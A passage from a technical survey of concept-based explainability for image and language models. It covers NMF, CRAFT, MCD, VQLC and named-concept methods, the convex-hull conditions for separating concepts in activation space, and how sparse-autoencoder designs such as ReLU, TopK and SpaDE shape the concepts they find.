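where $\bar u_i$ is the average amount of pattern $v_i$ in the picture, $b$ is a constant, and the leftover comes from whatever NMF failed to reconstruct. Suppose the three patches from the earlier example made up one picture, and the weights for "zebra" were (0.5, −0.1). The stripes pattern (4, 0) would have a weight of 2.0 and the grass pattern (0, 4) a weight of −0.4. The average amount of each is 0.5, so stripes contribute 1.0 and grass −0.2. The total of 0.8 is exactly what the network would calculate before adding the constant.

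Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove how far a good reconstruction can be trusted. They define the completeness error as the smallest typical error that anyone could achieve in predicting the network's outputs from the concepts. Because this compares outputs rather than correct labels, it avoids the gap in the earlier definition. They show that

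$$\text{completeness error}\;\le\;\text{fidelity error}\;\le\;L\times\text{reconstruction error}.$$

The fidelity error is how much the network's output typically changes when the reconstructed activations replace the original ones. $L$ is the most the output can change when the activation moves by one unit.

In the k-means example with three patches, replacing the lawn and the mixed patch with their shared centre, (1, 3), gives a reconstruction error of about 1.15 per patch. With the zebra weights, $L$ is about 0.51, so the fidelity error can be at most 0.59, and it is actually 0.49. If both weights were 1, the fidelity error would be zero, because the numbers in each of the three patches and in the centre add up to 4. A good reconstruction therefore guarantees a faithful prediction when $L$ is small, but a large reconstruction error doesn't prove that anything important is missing.

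Zhang and colleagues compared PCA, NMF and k-means on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on 200 bird species, using between 5 and 50 concepts per class. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, replacing the original network with the approximate one lowered accuracy by 2–5% for PCA and NMF.

They also asked 157 people to match a highlighted part of a photograph to one of five concepts from the same class, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

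| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA every time, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The clustering in this study also worked on grid positions, so it was similar to ACE but not the same method. There is good evidence that NMF gives more readable concepts than PCA, but its advantage over clustering is mainly in fidelity.

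According to Kůr and colleagues, an ICE user supplies the trained classifier, the class to explain, images from that class and the number of concepts. People still have to look at the highlighted regions and name them.

### CRAFT: splitting concepts and measuring their effect

Both ACE and ICE look for concepts at one layer, which the analyst chooses. A late layer can blend several concepts because the network draws members of the same class closer together. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by factorising more than once.

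CRAFT takes images that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not, and cuts them into rectangular crops. This avoids the grey filling that ACE puts around its segments. CRAFT then averages each crop's activations over the grid and applies NMF. If a resulting concept is hard to understand, the analyst can take the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and apply NMF to their activations at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts.

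Fel and colleagues tested this by showing people five crops and asking which one came from a different concept of the same class. Among 37 people without expertise, accuracy rose from 61% for the original concepts to 67% for the sub-concepts. Among 36 machine-learning experts, it rose from 70% to 75%, but this increase was not statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or the original concept, about three quarters of people chose the sub-concept. Splitting concepts seems to help somewhat, although people still often chose the wrong crop in the first task.

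CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score. Fel and colleagues argue that gradients become noisier the further a layer is from the output, so they measure larger changes instead. They multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and record how the output $Y$ varies. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

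where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random multipliers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variation that would remain, on average, if only concept $i$ could still change, so it includes the effects of combinations with other concepts. In the zebra picture, where stripes contributed 1.0 and grass −0.2, stripes would have an index of 1/1.04 = 0.96 and grass 0.04. The minus sign disappears, so the index can't show that grass counts against "zebra".

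In a test with more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of Sobol index changed the output faster than removing them in order of TCAV score. This supports ranking by Sobol index, but the test favours that ranking because the index is computed by scaling concepts down at random, which is very similar to removing them.

CRAFT also traces each concept back to the pixels that triggered it. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. A saliency map could show only which regions mattered, but CRAFT linked the decision to two concepts that the researchers interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow.

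Fel and colleagues also measured whether explanations helped people predict a network's answers to new images. They divided the accuracy of people who had seen explanations by that of people who had seen none, so 1 means no benefit. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, the best saliency method 1.34, and ACE 1.15. For a classifier of leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, hardly more than the 1.13 of a simple saliency map. For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, and no method helped.

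In ICE, Zhang and colleagues put every image position in the same table, where all positions share one set of patterns. This is hard to reconcile with one of Fel and colleagues' criticisms, that ICE treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts.

An analyst using CRAFT still chooses the number of concepts, decides which ones to split, and names them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label, which can lead people to see what they expect in them. They also note that NMF may have more than one solution, although their results varied little between runs.

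### MCD: concepts with more than one direction

In all the methods described so far, a concept is a single direction or the centre of a cluster. This may be too narrow, because one concept can vary in several ways, as ACE's three kinds of ocean surface show. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something with more dimensions. A plane could in principle represent wavy, calm and shiny water as one "ocean" concept.

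MCD finds the subspaces with sparse subspace clustering, which writes each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible and then groups activations that appear in each other's combinations. Activations in the same subspace can end up in the same group even if they are far apart. MCD then uses PCA to find the main directions within each group and a rule of thumb to choose how many to keep.

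MCD splits a new activation $\phi$ into one part for each of the $n_c$ concepts and a leftover part for everything outside them. If only averaging and class weights $w$ follow the layer, the class score splits in the same way, apart from the constant:

$$\phi\cdot w=\sum_{l=1}^{n_c+1}\phi^{\,l}\cdot w .$$

The equation always holds, because its last term is the leftover. Even irrelevant concepts would satisfy it, with nearly all of the score in the leftover. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the prediction the concepts cover together, and report that MCD needs far fewer concepts than earlier methods to reach a given level of coverage. But counting concepts favours MCD, because each of its concepts may contain several directions.

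The split also needs to be unique, and it may not be even if no two subspaces overlap. For example, the lines from zero through (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) meet only at zero, but the mixed patch at (2, 2) could lie entirely on the third line or be the sum of half of (4, 0) and half of (0, 4). Vielhaben and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the subspaces and the leftover together form a basis for the whole space.

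The user selects the images, which can come from one class or all classes, and interprets the results. MCD shows where in a picture each concept is active and how much each region adds to the class score, but a concept represented by a plane is harder to illustrate with a few examples than one represented by a line. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* builds on MCD and masks pictures differently.

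### Clustering the activations of language models

A language model produces an activation for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The same word gets different activations in different contexts, so clustering these activations can separate its meanings. One such method, LACOAT (2024), uses hierarchical clustering, which starts with each token in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the memory it needs.

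*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes VQLC, a method that needs less computation. A small network first adjusts each activation, and VQLC replaces the result with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. A second small network approximately reconstructs the original activation from that entry. Training improves this reconstruction and moves each entry towards the average of the activations assigned to it. Tokens with the same entry form one concept. In the factorisation view, VQLC is closest to k-means because each token gets exactly one concept, but VQLC first learns a space in which to group the tokens.

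With 500,000 tokens, VQLC used 2.5 GB of memory and took about 9 minutes, while K-means used 17.5 GB and took about 7 minutes. LACOAT needed 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the concepts mattered by removing a concept's direction from the activation that determined the model's answer and measuring how much the model's confidence changed. They used three classification tasks: news topics, film reviews and toxic comments. Across three of the models, removing VQLC's concepts caused the largest change in 6 of 9 comparisons. They also asked three language models to rank the concepts by how well each fitted the model's output, and VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 comparisons.

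The two measures sometimes rank the methods differently. For Meta's older Llama-2 model, VQLC caused the largest change in confidence on all three tasks, but the judges didn't rank it first on any. Some of the changes were also tiny, such as 0.028 for VQLC and 0.010 for k-means on news topics. The memory savings are therefore better established than the improvement in the concepts.

Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with a ready-made sparse autoencoder for a Qwen model. They kept only the strongest latent for each token and averaged the activations of all tokens that shared it.

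| Task | Change in confidence, VQLC | Change in confidence, sparse autoencoder | Concepts, VQLC | Concepts, sparse autoencoder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News topics | 0.444 | 0.338 | 399 | 1,834 |
| Film reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 398 | 601 |
| Toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 398 | 918 |

This comparison provides little information about sparse autoencoders as people normally use them. They are meant to describe an activation with several latents at once, and keeping only the strongest one is like recording the mixed patch as either stripes or grass. Yu and colleagues call the comparison complementary and don't treat the sparse autoencoder as a baseline.

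People still choose the size of the codebook and work out what each concept means from its most frequent tokens. For example, one concept in the news data included "GDP", "Oil" and "Earnings", and another included "VoIP" and "Wi-Fi".

### Concepts that arrive with names

Some recent methods start with words, so nobody has to name a cluster afterwards. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, use a vision-language model, which accepts pictures and produces text, to write several descriptions of each unlabelled image. CLIP, a separate network that measures how well a text matches a picture, then scores each description. For a description $c$ of image $x$, the score is

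$$R(c,x)=\log\frac{\exp(t_c\cdot v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(t_c\cdot v_{x'}/\tau)},$$

where $t_c$ and $v_x$ are CLIP's number lists for the text and the image, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum covers a batch of 1,300 images. A description scores well if it fits its own image much better than the others. The researchers pair high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones, train the vision-language model to prefer the former, and repeat the process for ten rounds.

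S²COPE's scoring favors almost the opposite of what ACE's filters keep. ACE drops patterns that appear in too few photographs, whereas in S²COPE a detail that appears in every photograph does not raise a description's score. For example, ACE would keep the asphalt under police vans, but an S²COPE description would gain little from mentioning it if every picture in the batch showed a van on a road.

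Xiang and colleagues trained the model on photographs of plants and animals, then tested its concepts on eight sets of images, including medical scans and galaxies. They described each image by its CLIP similarity to every concept and trained a simple classifier on those similarities. The classifier was more accurate than four earlier concept-based methods on all eight sets, beating the best of the four by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The lead ranged from 0.5 points on gravitational-wave data to 13 points on galaxies. Without training, the same vision-language model did 8 to 23 points worse.

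In photographs of skin lesions, the concepts revealed coloured patches that appeared mainly next to benign lesions. Removing the training images that these concepts flagged and retraining the classifier reduced the error rate that the patches caused on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%, a useful improvement that still left most of the problem.

S²COPE needs no labels for the images it studies, but CLIP and the vision-language model both learned from large amounts of human-written text. S²COPE is therefore unlikely to propose a pattern that these models can't match to words. Its concepts also describe images, not the activations of a network that someone wants to explain. Finding "coloured patch" in the skin photographs shows that the patches are there and that a classifier could exploit them, but not that a hospital's existing classifier does.

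Xiang and colleagues describe another method from 2026, M-CBM, which still draws its concepts from a particular network. It uses a sparse autoencoder to extract patterns from a trained classifier. A language model that can interpret images then names the patterns, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues named ACE's concepts themselves.

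## When can a concept be separated in activation space?

To turn a CAV into a yes-or-no answer, an analyst needs a threshold as well as a direction, so that the concept counts as present when an activation lies far enough in that direction. With direction $w$ and threshold $\beta$, the activations $x$ that count are those with

$$w\cdot x>\beta .$$

A latent in a standard sparse autoencoder switches on by the same rule. The points where $w\cdot x$ equals $\beta$ form a flat boundary, and the rule is met everywhere on one side of it, a region called a half-space. A half-space extends without limit, so it can include activations that are far apart. With the earlier CAV of (0.8, 0.6) and a threshold of 1, for example, (1, 1) and (10, −11) both count because both score 1.4. One direction can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates its examples from everything else.

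### Convex hulls

Half-spaces are convex, which means that if two points lie in one, so does the whole straight line between them. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) point out in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that the overlap of two convex regions (the points that meet one condition "and" the other) is also convex, but their union (the points that meet one condition "or" the other) may not be.

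The convex hull of a set of points, written $\mathrm{Conv}$, is the smallest convex region that contains them all. For nails in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the original points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues use convex hulls to work out when latents can isolate a concept. Let $C$ be the concept's activations and $D$ all the others in the data. A single latent can switch on for all of $C$ and none of $D$ if and only if

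$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing ,$$

which means that the two hulls don't meet. (The bar adds the edge of a region and makes no difference when there are finitely many examples.) If the hulls did share a point, it would be an average of concept examples, which all score above the threshold, and also an average of other examples, which don't. No point can do both. If the hulls are apart, a boundary halfway between their two closest points divides them.

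Several latents can do more. Suppose the concept counts as present only when all the latents in a chosen group are on. Such a group can isolate the concept if and only if

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing ,$$

so the concept's hull must contain no non-concept point. Any latent that is on for every concept example is on throughout their hull, so adding latents can never remove an intruder from inside it. Each point outside the hull can have a boundary of its own to cut it off, which for a finite set of examples takes at most one latent per unwanted point.

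Both results say what latents could represent if someone were free to choose them. They don't say what training will find. In one sparse autoencoder that Zhang and colleagues trained on artificial data, the best single latent had an F1 score of only 0.475 for a concept that one flat boundary could isolate perfectly. (The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the concept's examples a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.)

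### Three arrangements in the plane

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and a concept's examples all lie to one side of the other examples. The concept's examples are at (3, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the others are at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The convex hulls of the two groups are triangles that don't touch. Their closest points are (3, 0) and (1, 0), so the boundary $x=2$ separates the triangles, and one latent is enough to detect the concept.

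Now put the concept at (0, 0) and surround it with other examples at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). The concept lies inside the hull of its neighbours, so no single half-space works. Because (0, 0) is halfway between (3, 0) and (−3, 0), its score is the average of theirs, and a latent that is on in the middle must be on for at least one of them. The same applies to the vertical pair. The best possible latent therefore picks up two wrong examples along with the right one, for an F1 score of 0.5. Two latents can solve the problem together:

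$$x+y<2\quad\text{and}\quad x+y>-2 .$$

The first condition removes (3, 0) and (0, 3), the second removes (−3, 0) and (0, −3), and (0, 0) meets both.

A concept split into two parts is harder to separate. Suppose its examples are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with another concept at (0, 0). The convex hull of its examples is the line segment between them, which passes through the other concept, so no group of latents can isolate the split concept, however large the group is. The rule "$x<-2$ or $x>2$" would describe it, but a group of latents can't express an "or".

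Clustering has the same problem. K-means draws a flat boundary midway between each pair of neighbouring centres, so each cluster occupies a convex region. With three clusters, it would return the two halves of the split concept as separate concepts, and someone would have to notice that they belong together. With two clusters, it would merge one half with the concept in the middle.

Whether a concept can be separated also depends on the layer. If a later layer computed $x^2$ as a third number, the split concept would be at (−3, 0, 9) and (3, 0, 9) and the other concept at (0, 0, 0). A single boundary at 4.5 on the third number would then separate them.

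Even a successful separation may fit the concept loosely. The strip that isolates the surrounded concept also contains (50, −50), which is far from the concept. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish separation, which depends only on the data, from approximation, which also counts any empty space in the region as error. Two more boundaries would close the strip into a square. For a smooth, rounded convex concept in $r$ dimensions, they show that the error of the best group of $m$ latents shrinks at least as fast as $m^{-2/(r-1)}$. Doubling the number of latents halves this bound in three dimensions but lowers it by only about 1.4% in 101 dimensions, so a tight fit could require very many latents unless the concept varies in only a few dimensions.

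### A CAV with no direction

Training a classifier is not the only way to get a CAV. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, describe an alternative that subtracts the average activation of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it. They cite earlier work by Pahde and colleagues that found this version more robust to noise. For the surrounded concept, however, it gives

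$$(0,0)-\tfrac14\bigl[(3,0)+(-3,0)+(0,3)+(0,-3)\bigr]=(0,0).$$

This vector has length zero, so it has no direction, even though two latents can isolate the concept perfectly.

Real data would rarely balance so exactly, which makes the failure harder to notice. If the neighbour at (3, 0) were at (3.4, 0), the difference would be (−0.1, 0). Rescaling that to length one gives (−1, 0), which looks as valid as any other CAV but reflects only the position of one example. Refitting the CAV on fresh random images, as Kim and colleagues did, should reveal the problem, because the direction would keep changing.

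### Why separable classes don't guarantee separable concepts

Networks train on class labels, without labels for the concepts people later ask about. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is therefore no reason to expect a flat boundary between examples with a concept and examples without it, even in a network that separates its classes perfectly.

In the last step of a typical classifier, the score for class $k$ is $\alpha_k\cdot h+\beta_k$, where $h$ is the activation in the layer before. The boundary between lions and tigers lies where their scores are equal:

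$$(\alpha_{\text{lion}}-\alpha_{\text{tiger}})\cdot h+(\beta_{\text{lion}}-\beta_{\text{tiger}})=0 .$$

The network's boundary between two classes is flat. To be accurate, the network therefore has to arrange its activations so that a flat boundary separates each pair of classes. But it can be accurate without a flat boundary that separates striped animals, such as tigers and zebras, from unstriped ones, such as lions and cows.

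For example, suppose tigers are at (−1, 1), zebras at (1, −1), lions at (1, 1) and cows at (−1, −1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three. But the segment from tigers to zebras crosses the segment from lions to cows at (0, 0), so the convex hulls of the striped and unstriped animals intersect, and no single direction separates the two groups. Two latents could still isolate the striped animals, using the two bounds in $-1<x+y<1$.

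Stripes can also become a split concept in an accurate classifier. If we leave out the cows and place lions at (0, 0), between tigers at (−3, 0) and zebras at (3, 0), then scores of $-2x$ for tigers, $2x$ for zebras and a constant 3 for lions classify all three animals correctly. The hull of the striped animals contains the lions, and no group of latents can separate the striped animals from the lions.

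The argument shows that a network can do its job without separating a concept linearly. How often this happens is a question for experiments.

### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region, which can have a curved boundary and several pieces. They still ask people for examples with and without the concept. They then define a density that is high near examples with the concept and low near examples without it:

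$$\rho(h)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h_n^{+})-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\kappa(h,h_n^{-}).$$

Here $h_n^{+}$ and $h_n^{-}$ are the activations of the two kinds of example, and $\kappa$ is a kernel, a function whose value is larger the closer two activations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma^2\|h-h'\|^2)$, where $\gamma$ controls how quickly the value falls with distance.

With $\gamma=0.5$ and each kind of example averaged separately, the split concept has a density of about 0.39 at both (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and −0.89 at (0, 0), so the sign of the density is enough to separate the concept. Calculating the density is slow because each new activation must be compared with every example. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore draw the region with a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but keeps only some of the examples.

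Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of bird. For each concept, they trained one classifier with a flat boundary and one with a curved boundary, using 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. On new examples, the curved boundaries were substantially more accurate, especially in the later layers. In the layer just before the bird network's output, their accuracy averaged 93%. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the smaller gap in early layers to those layers having more dimensions, which makes a flat separation easier to find.

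They also replaced the TCAV score with a TCAR score, which is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the region. For each class and concept, they compared both scores with the share of the class's images that show the concept, according to human labels. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV across the birds, and 1.00 and 0.60 across the digits.

This comparison is more informative about locating concepts than about explaining predictions. A TCAV score measures sensitivity, so it doesn't estimate how many crows have yellow wings. A TCAR score doesn't involve the class score, so it can be 1 for a concept that has no effect on the network's prediction.

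Curved boundaries also make explanations less simple, because an analyst can no longer summarise a concept with a single direction. A CAV gives one direction that applies everywhere, whereas a region has only local directions, given by the slope of the density at each point. For the split concept, "more of the concept" means moving right from (2, 0) and left from (−2, 0). Crabbé and van der Schaar show how to use these local directions in place of the CAV when calculating sensitivities.

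The analyst also has to choose a kernel. On the digits, the Matérn kernel classified every training example correctly, but the Gaussian kernel did better on held-out examples. With a narrow enough kernel, a classifier can enclose each example in its own small region and so separate any set of distinct points, even if they share no theme. Accuracy on the digits levelled off only at about 200 examples of each kind, many more than TCAV usually needs.

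A flat boundary is enough to separate some concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar used one to look for five grades of prostate cancer in a network that predicts whether patients die of the disease, and it was 90–100% accurate on held-out patients. The network's inputs included the two scores from which doctors calculate the grade, which probably helped. It seems sensible to try a flat boundary first and accept a curved one only if it is clearly more accurate on new examples.

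### Testing for a flat boundary

The most direct measure of separation is the error of a linear classifier. For a finite set of examples, a flat boundary can separate two classes without error exactly when their convex hulls don't meet. Zhang and colleagues test for this by training a linear classifier with a very heavy penalty for errors. If errors remain, they report the share of examples on the wrong side of the boundary. In their test on sentences from Yelp reviews, one-star sentences were the easiest to separate from the rest and four-star sentences the hardest, perhaps because three-star and five-star sentences are both similar to four-star ones.

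The test means little when the examples are few and the dimensions many. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "building", on activations from ResNet50, using 50 images that showed the concept and 50 that didn't for each concept. Every classifier split its training images perfectly. This would very likely have happened even with random labels, because in a space with at least 99 dimensions a flat boundary can divide 100 points in any way, unless the points have some special arrangement. On new images, average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

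Even accuracy on new images can be misleading. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that the first classifier had wrongly identified as containing the concept, and used them as positive examples to train a second classifier. Although none of its training images contained the concept, the second classifier recognised it with 74% accuracy, evidently by using things that tend to appear with it. The first classifier's 81% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence of a direction for "horse" than it sounds. It may be fairer to describe it as seven points above the accuracy of a classifier trained without any images of horses.

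Tětková and colleagues measure convexity instead. They take two activations that the network assigns to the same class, place ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, and feed each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of points that stay in the class. To handle curved regions, they also link each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, find the shortest route between two members of a class, and measure how much of that route stays in the class. The earlier ring of silver coins would score badly on the straight-line test but could score well on the second, because the route can follow the ring.

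They found approximately convex regions in networks for images, sound, text, human movement and medical scans. But these regions belong to classes, and a network that ends in the usual linear step has convex class regions in its last layer by construction. As the tiger and zebra examples show, convex class regions don't establish that a concept like "striped" has a convex region too.

### Measuring distances between concepts

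Other measures need no classifier. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), which follows concepts through the layers of language models, divides the distance between two groups' average activations by their typical spread:

$$S=\frac{\|\bar h_A-\bar h_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B)}} .$$

The term $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of a group's variances over all dimensions. The paper warns that $S$ does not necessarily track linear separability, because a few dimensions with a large spread can dominate it. Suppose two concepts differ by 2 in one dimension, with almost no variation within each concept, while a second, irrelevant dimension has a standard deviation of 10 in both. Then $S$ is only about 0.2, even though a flat boundary separates the concepts perfectly.

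A second blind spot is that two groups can have the same average but different shapes. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, look for such differences by comparing covariance matrices, which record how much a group spreads in each direction:

$$\tilde F=\frac{\|\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2\|_F}{\tfrac12(\|\Sigma_1\|_F+\|\Sigma_2\|_F)} .$$

The result is at most 2, and it is 0 when the two groups spread in the same way. The two measures give the following results for the three arrangements in the plane.

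| Arrangement | One latent enough? | Several latents enough? | $S$ | $\tilde F$ |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Concept beside its neighbours | Yes | Yes | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Surrounded concept | No | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Split concept | No | No | 0 | 2 |

The covariance measure detects a difference that the averages don't show, but neither distinguishes the surrounded concept from the split one. To do that, an analyst has to check what lies inside the hull.

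Ponde and colleagues use these and other distances to study what they call conceptual separation, meaning whether examples of a concept form a coherent group and whether related concepts lie closer together than unrelated ones. In two image classifiers, they averaged the activations of 100 pictures of each concept and rescaled the average to add up to 1, which gave a "blueprint" $Q$ for that concept. They rescaled each new picture's activations the same way to get $P$, and measured its mismatch with $Q$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k P_k\log(P_k/Q_k)$. If the blueprint were (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a picture with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) would have a divergence of 0.02, and one with (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) would have a divergence of 1.10.

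Each picture of a cat, dog or car was closest to the blueprint for its own class, and cats were closer to dogs than to cars. The networks had no class for rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral patterns, and pictures of it matched each other much less well. People recognise rangoli easily, but it would probably be hard to gather into one concept by grouping similar activations.

Ponde and colleagues compared pairs of topics in two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and the older BERT-large, using 100 sentences per topic. They divided the distance between topics by the average distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

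| Pair | Ratio, GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio, BERT-large | $\tilde F$, GPT-OSS-20B | $\tilde F$, BERT-large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 | 1.238 | 1.267 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 | 1.268 | 1.195 |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 | 0.416 | 0.492 |

They conclude that separation weakens as topics become harder for people to tell apart. Separation clearly collapses for hate speech, but it does not clearly weaken before that. BERT's ratio was slightly higher for the two branches of computer science than for computer science and Shakespeare, although they describe the ratios as dropping. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times to test whether the differences in shape could be due to chance. The difference for hate speech was marginal in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.025) and not significant in BERT (p = 0.130).

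Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of separation doesn't make classification impossible. They didn't train a classifier on the tweets, so the distances they measured may miss a useful boundary. They also averaged the activations of all the tokens in each tweet, which could hide a signal carried by one or two words.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) provides some evidence for this possibility. It scores individual tokens or image patches against a concept vector and counts one as separable if it scores higher than 98% of those from outside the concept. Only a limited share of the concept's tokens passed, but in many settings a substantial share of the texts and images contained at least one that did. The share of texts and images should be compared with a baseline, however, because 2% of outside tokens pass by definition. If tokens were independent, about 87% of 100-token texts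 without the concept would also contain at least one token that passed.

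## How does the choice of method decide which concepts appear?

A sparse autoencoder learns where to place its boundaries during training, but its design limits their possible shapes. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every design therefore builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged. Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations about equally well but find different concepts, because each can isolate only the concepts that fit its assumption.

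### From an activation rule to a region

The encoder is the part of a sparse autoencoder that decides how much of each latent an activation contains. It starts by giving every latent a score, $v=W^{\top}x+b$, where each column of $W$ is one latent's direction. An activation function then replaces the list of scores with the nearest list in a fixed set $S$, a step known as a projection:

$$\Pi_S(v)=\arg\min_{\pi\in S}\|\pi-v\|^2 .$$

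Designs differ mainly in the set $S$. With ReLU, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers, so negative scores become zero and the rest stay the same. With TopK, the lists in $S$ also have at most $k$ entries above zero, so TopK keeps only the $k$ highest positive scores. JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero. Hindupur and colleagues show that JumpReLU combines two projections of this kind.

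Suppose three latents have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4. ReLU gives (0.9, 0.5, 0). TopK with $k=1$ gives (0.9, 0, 0), and so does JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.6. The second latent is active only under ReLU, even though its score is the same in all three cases.

The rule also determines the shape of a latent's activation region. Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a latent is on depends only on its own score, so its region is a half-space. Under TopK, a latent's score must also be among the k highest, so some of its region's boundaries lie where two latents have equal scores. In the version that Hindupur and colleagues analyse, these boundaries all pass through one point. If that point is zero, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the same latents on. The regions are then wedges that meet at zero, and they can separate concepts by angle but not by distance from zero.

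TopK also allows the same number of latents for every input, so a concept that varies in 30 independent ways gets no more latents than one that varies in six.

A latent detects a concept cleanly only if the region where it activates matches the part of activation space that the concept occupies. Hindupur and colleagues call this match a duality because researchers can work out which arrangements of concepts suit a given encoder, or design an encoder to suit a known arrangement.

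### An encoder based on distance

To show how such a design might work, they built SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. It gives each latent a prototype $w_i$, which is a location in activation space instead of a direction, and scores the latent by how close the activation is to that location:

$$z=\mathrm{Sparsemax}\bigl(-\lambda\, d(x,W)\bigr),\qquad d(x,W)_i=\|x-w_i\|^2 .$$

Sparsemax projects the scores onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It would turn the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4 into 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The autoencoder learns a number $\lambda$ that controls how sharply the scores fall with distance, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents on. Training also penalises the distance between an activation and the prototypes it switches on, which pulls the prototypes towards the data.

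| Encoder | Shape of a latent's region | What concepts must be like | Can the number of active latents vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | Separable by a flat boundary | Yes |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | Separable by a flat boundary | Yes |
| TopK | Wedges that meet at one point | Separable by angle, with the same number of dimensions each | No |
| SpaDE | Flat-sided region near a prototype | Separable by distance | Yes |

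The surrounded concept from the previous section, at (0, 0) with neighbours three units away on each side, needed two ReLU latents but needs only one with SpaDE. If each of the five points has its own prototype and $\lambda=1$, the scores at (0, 0) are 0 for the middle latent and −9 for the others, so the middle latent receives the whole amount. At (3, 0) it receives nothing.

SpaDE does no better than ReLU on the split concept, which has examples at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and another concept between them. It follows from the formula that latent $k$ is on exactly when

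$$\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda\|x-w_k\|^2-\lambda\|x-w_i\|^2\bigr)<1 .$$

The squared terms in $x$ cancel inside each bracket, and the remaining terms define a convex region. A latent that is on at two points must therefore be on at every point on the line segment between them. Hindupur and colleagues describe the region as a union of polytopes, but this description is too broad because such a union need not be convex.

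A single TopK latent can isolate the split concept, which no group of ReLU latents can do. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper also gave the convex hull conditions, three latents have scores of 1, $x+2$ and $-x+2$, and only the two with the highest scores are active. The latent with the constant score is active at $x=-3$, where the scores are 1, −1 and 5, and at $x=3$, where they are 1, 5 and −1. It is inactive at $x=0$, where the scores are 1, 2 and 2.

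### Testing the assumptions

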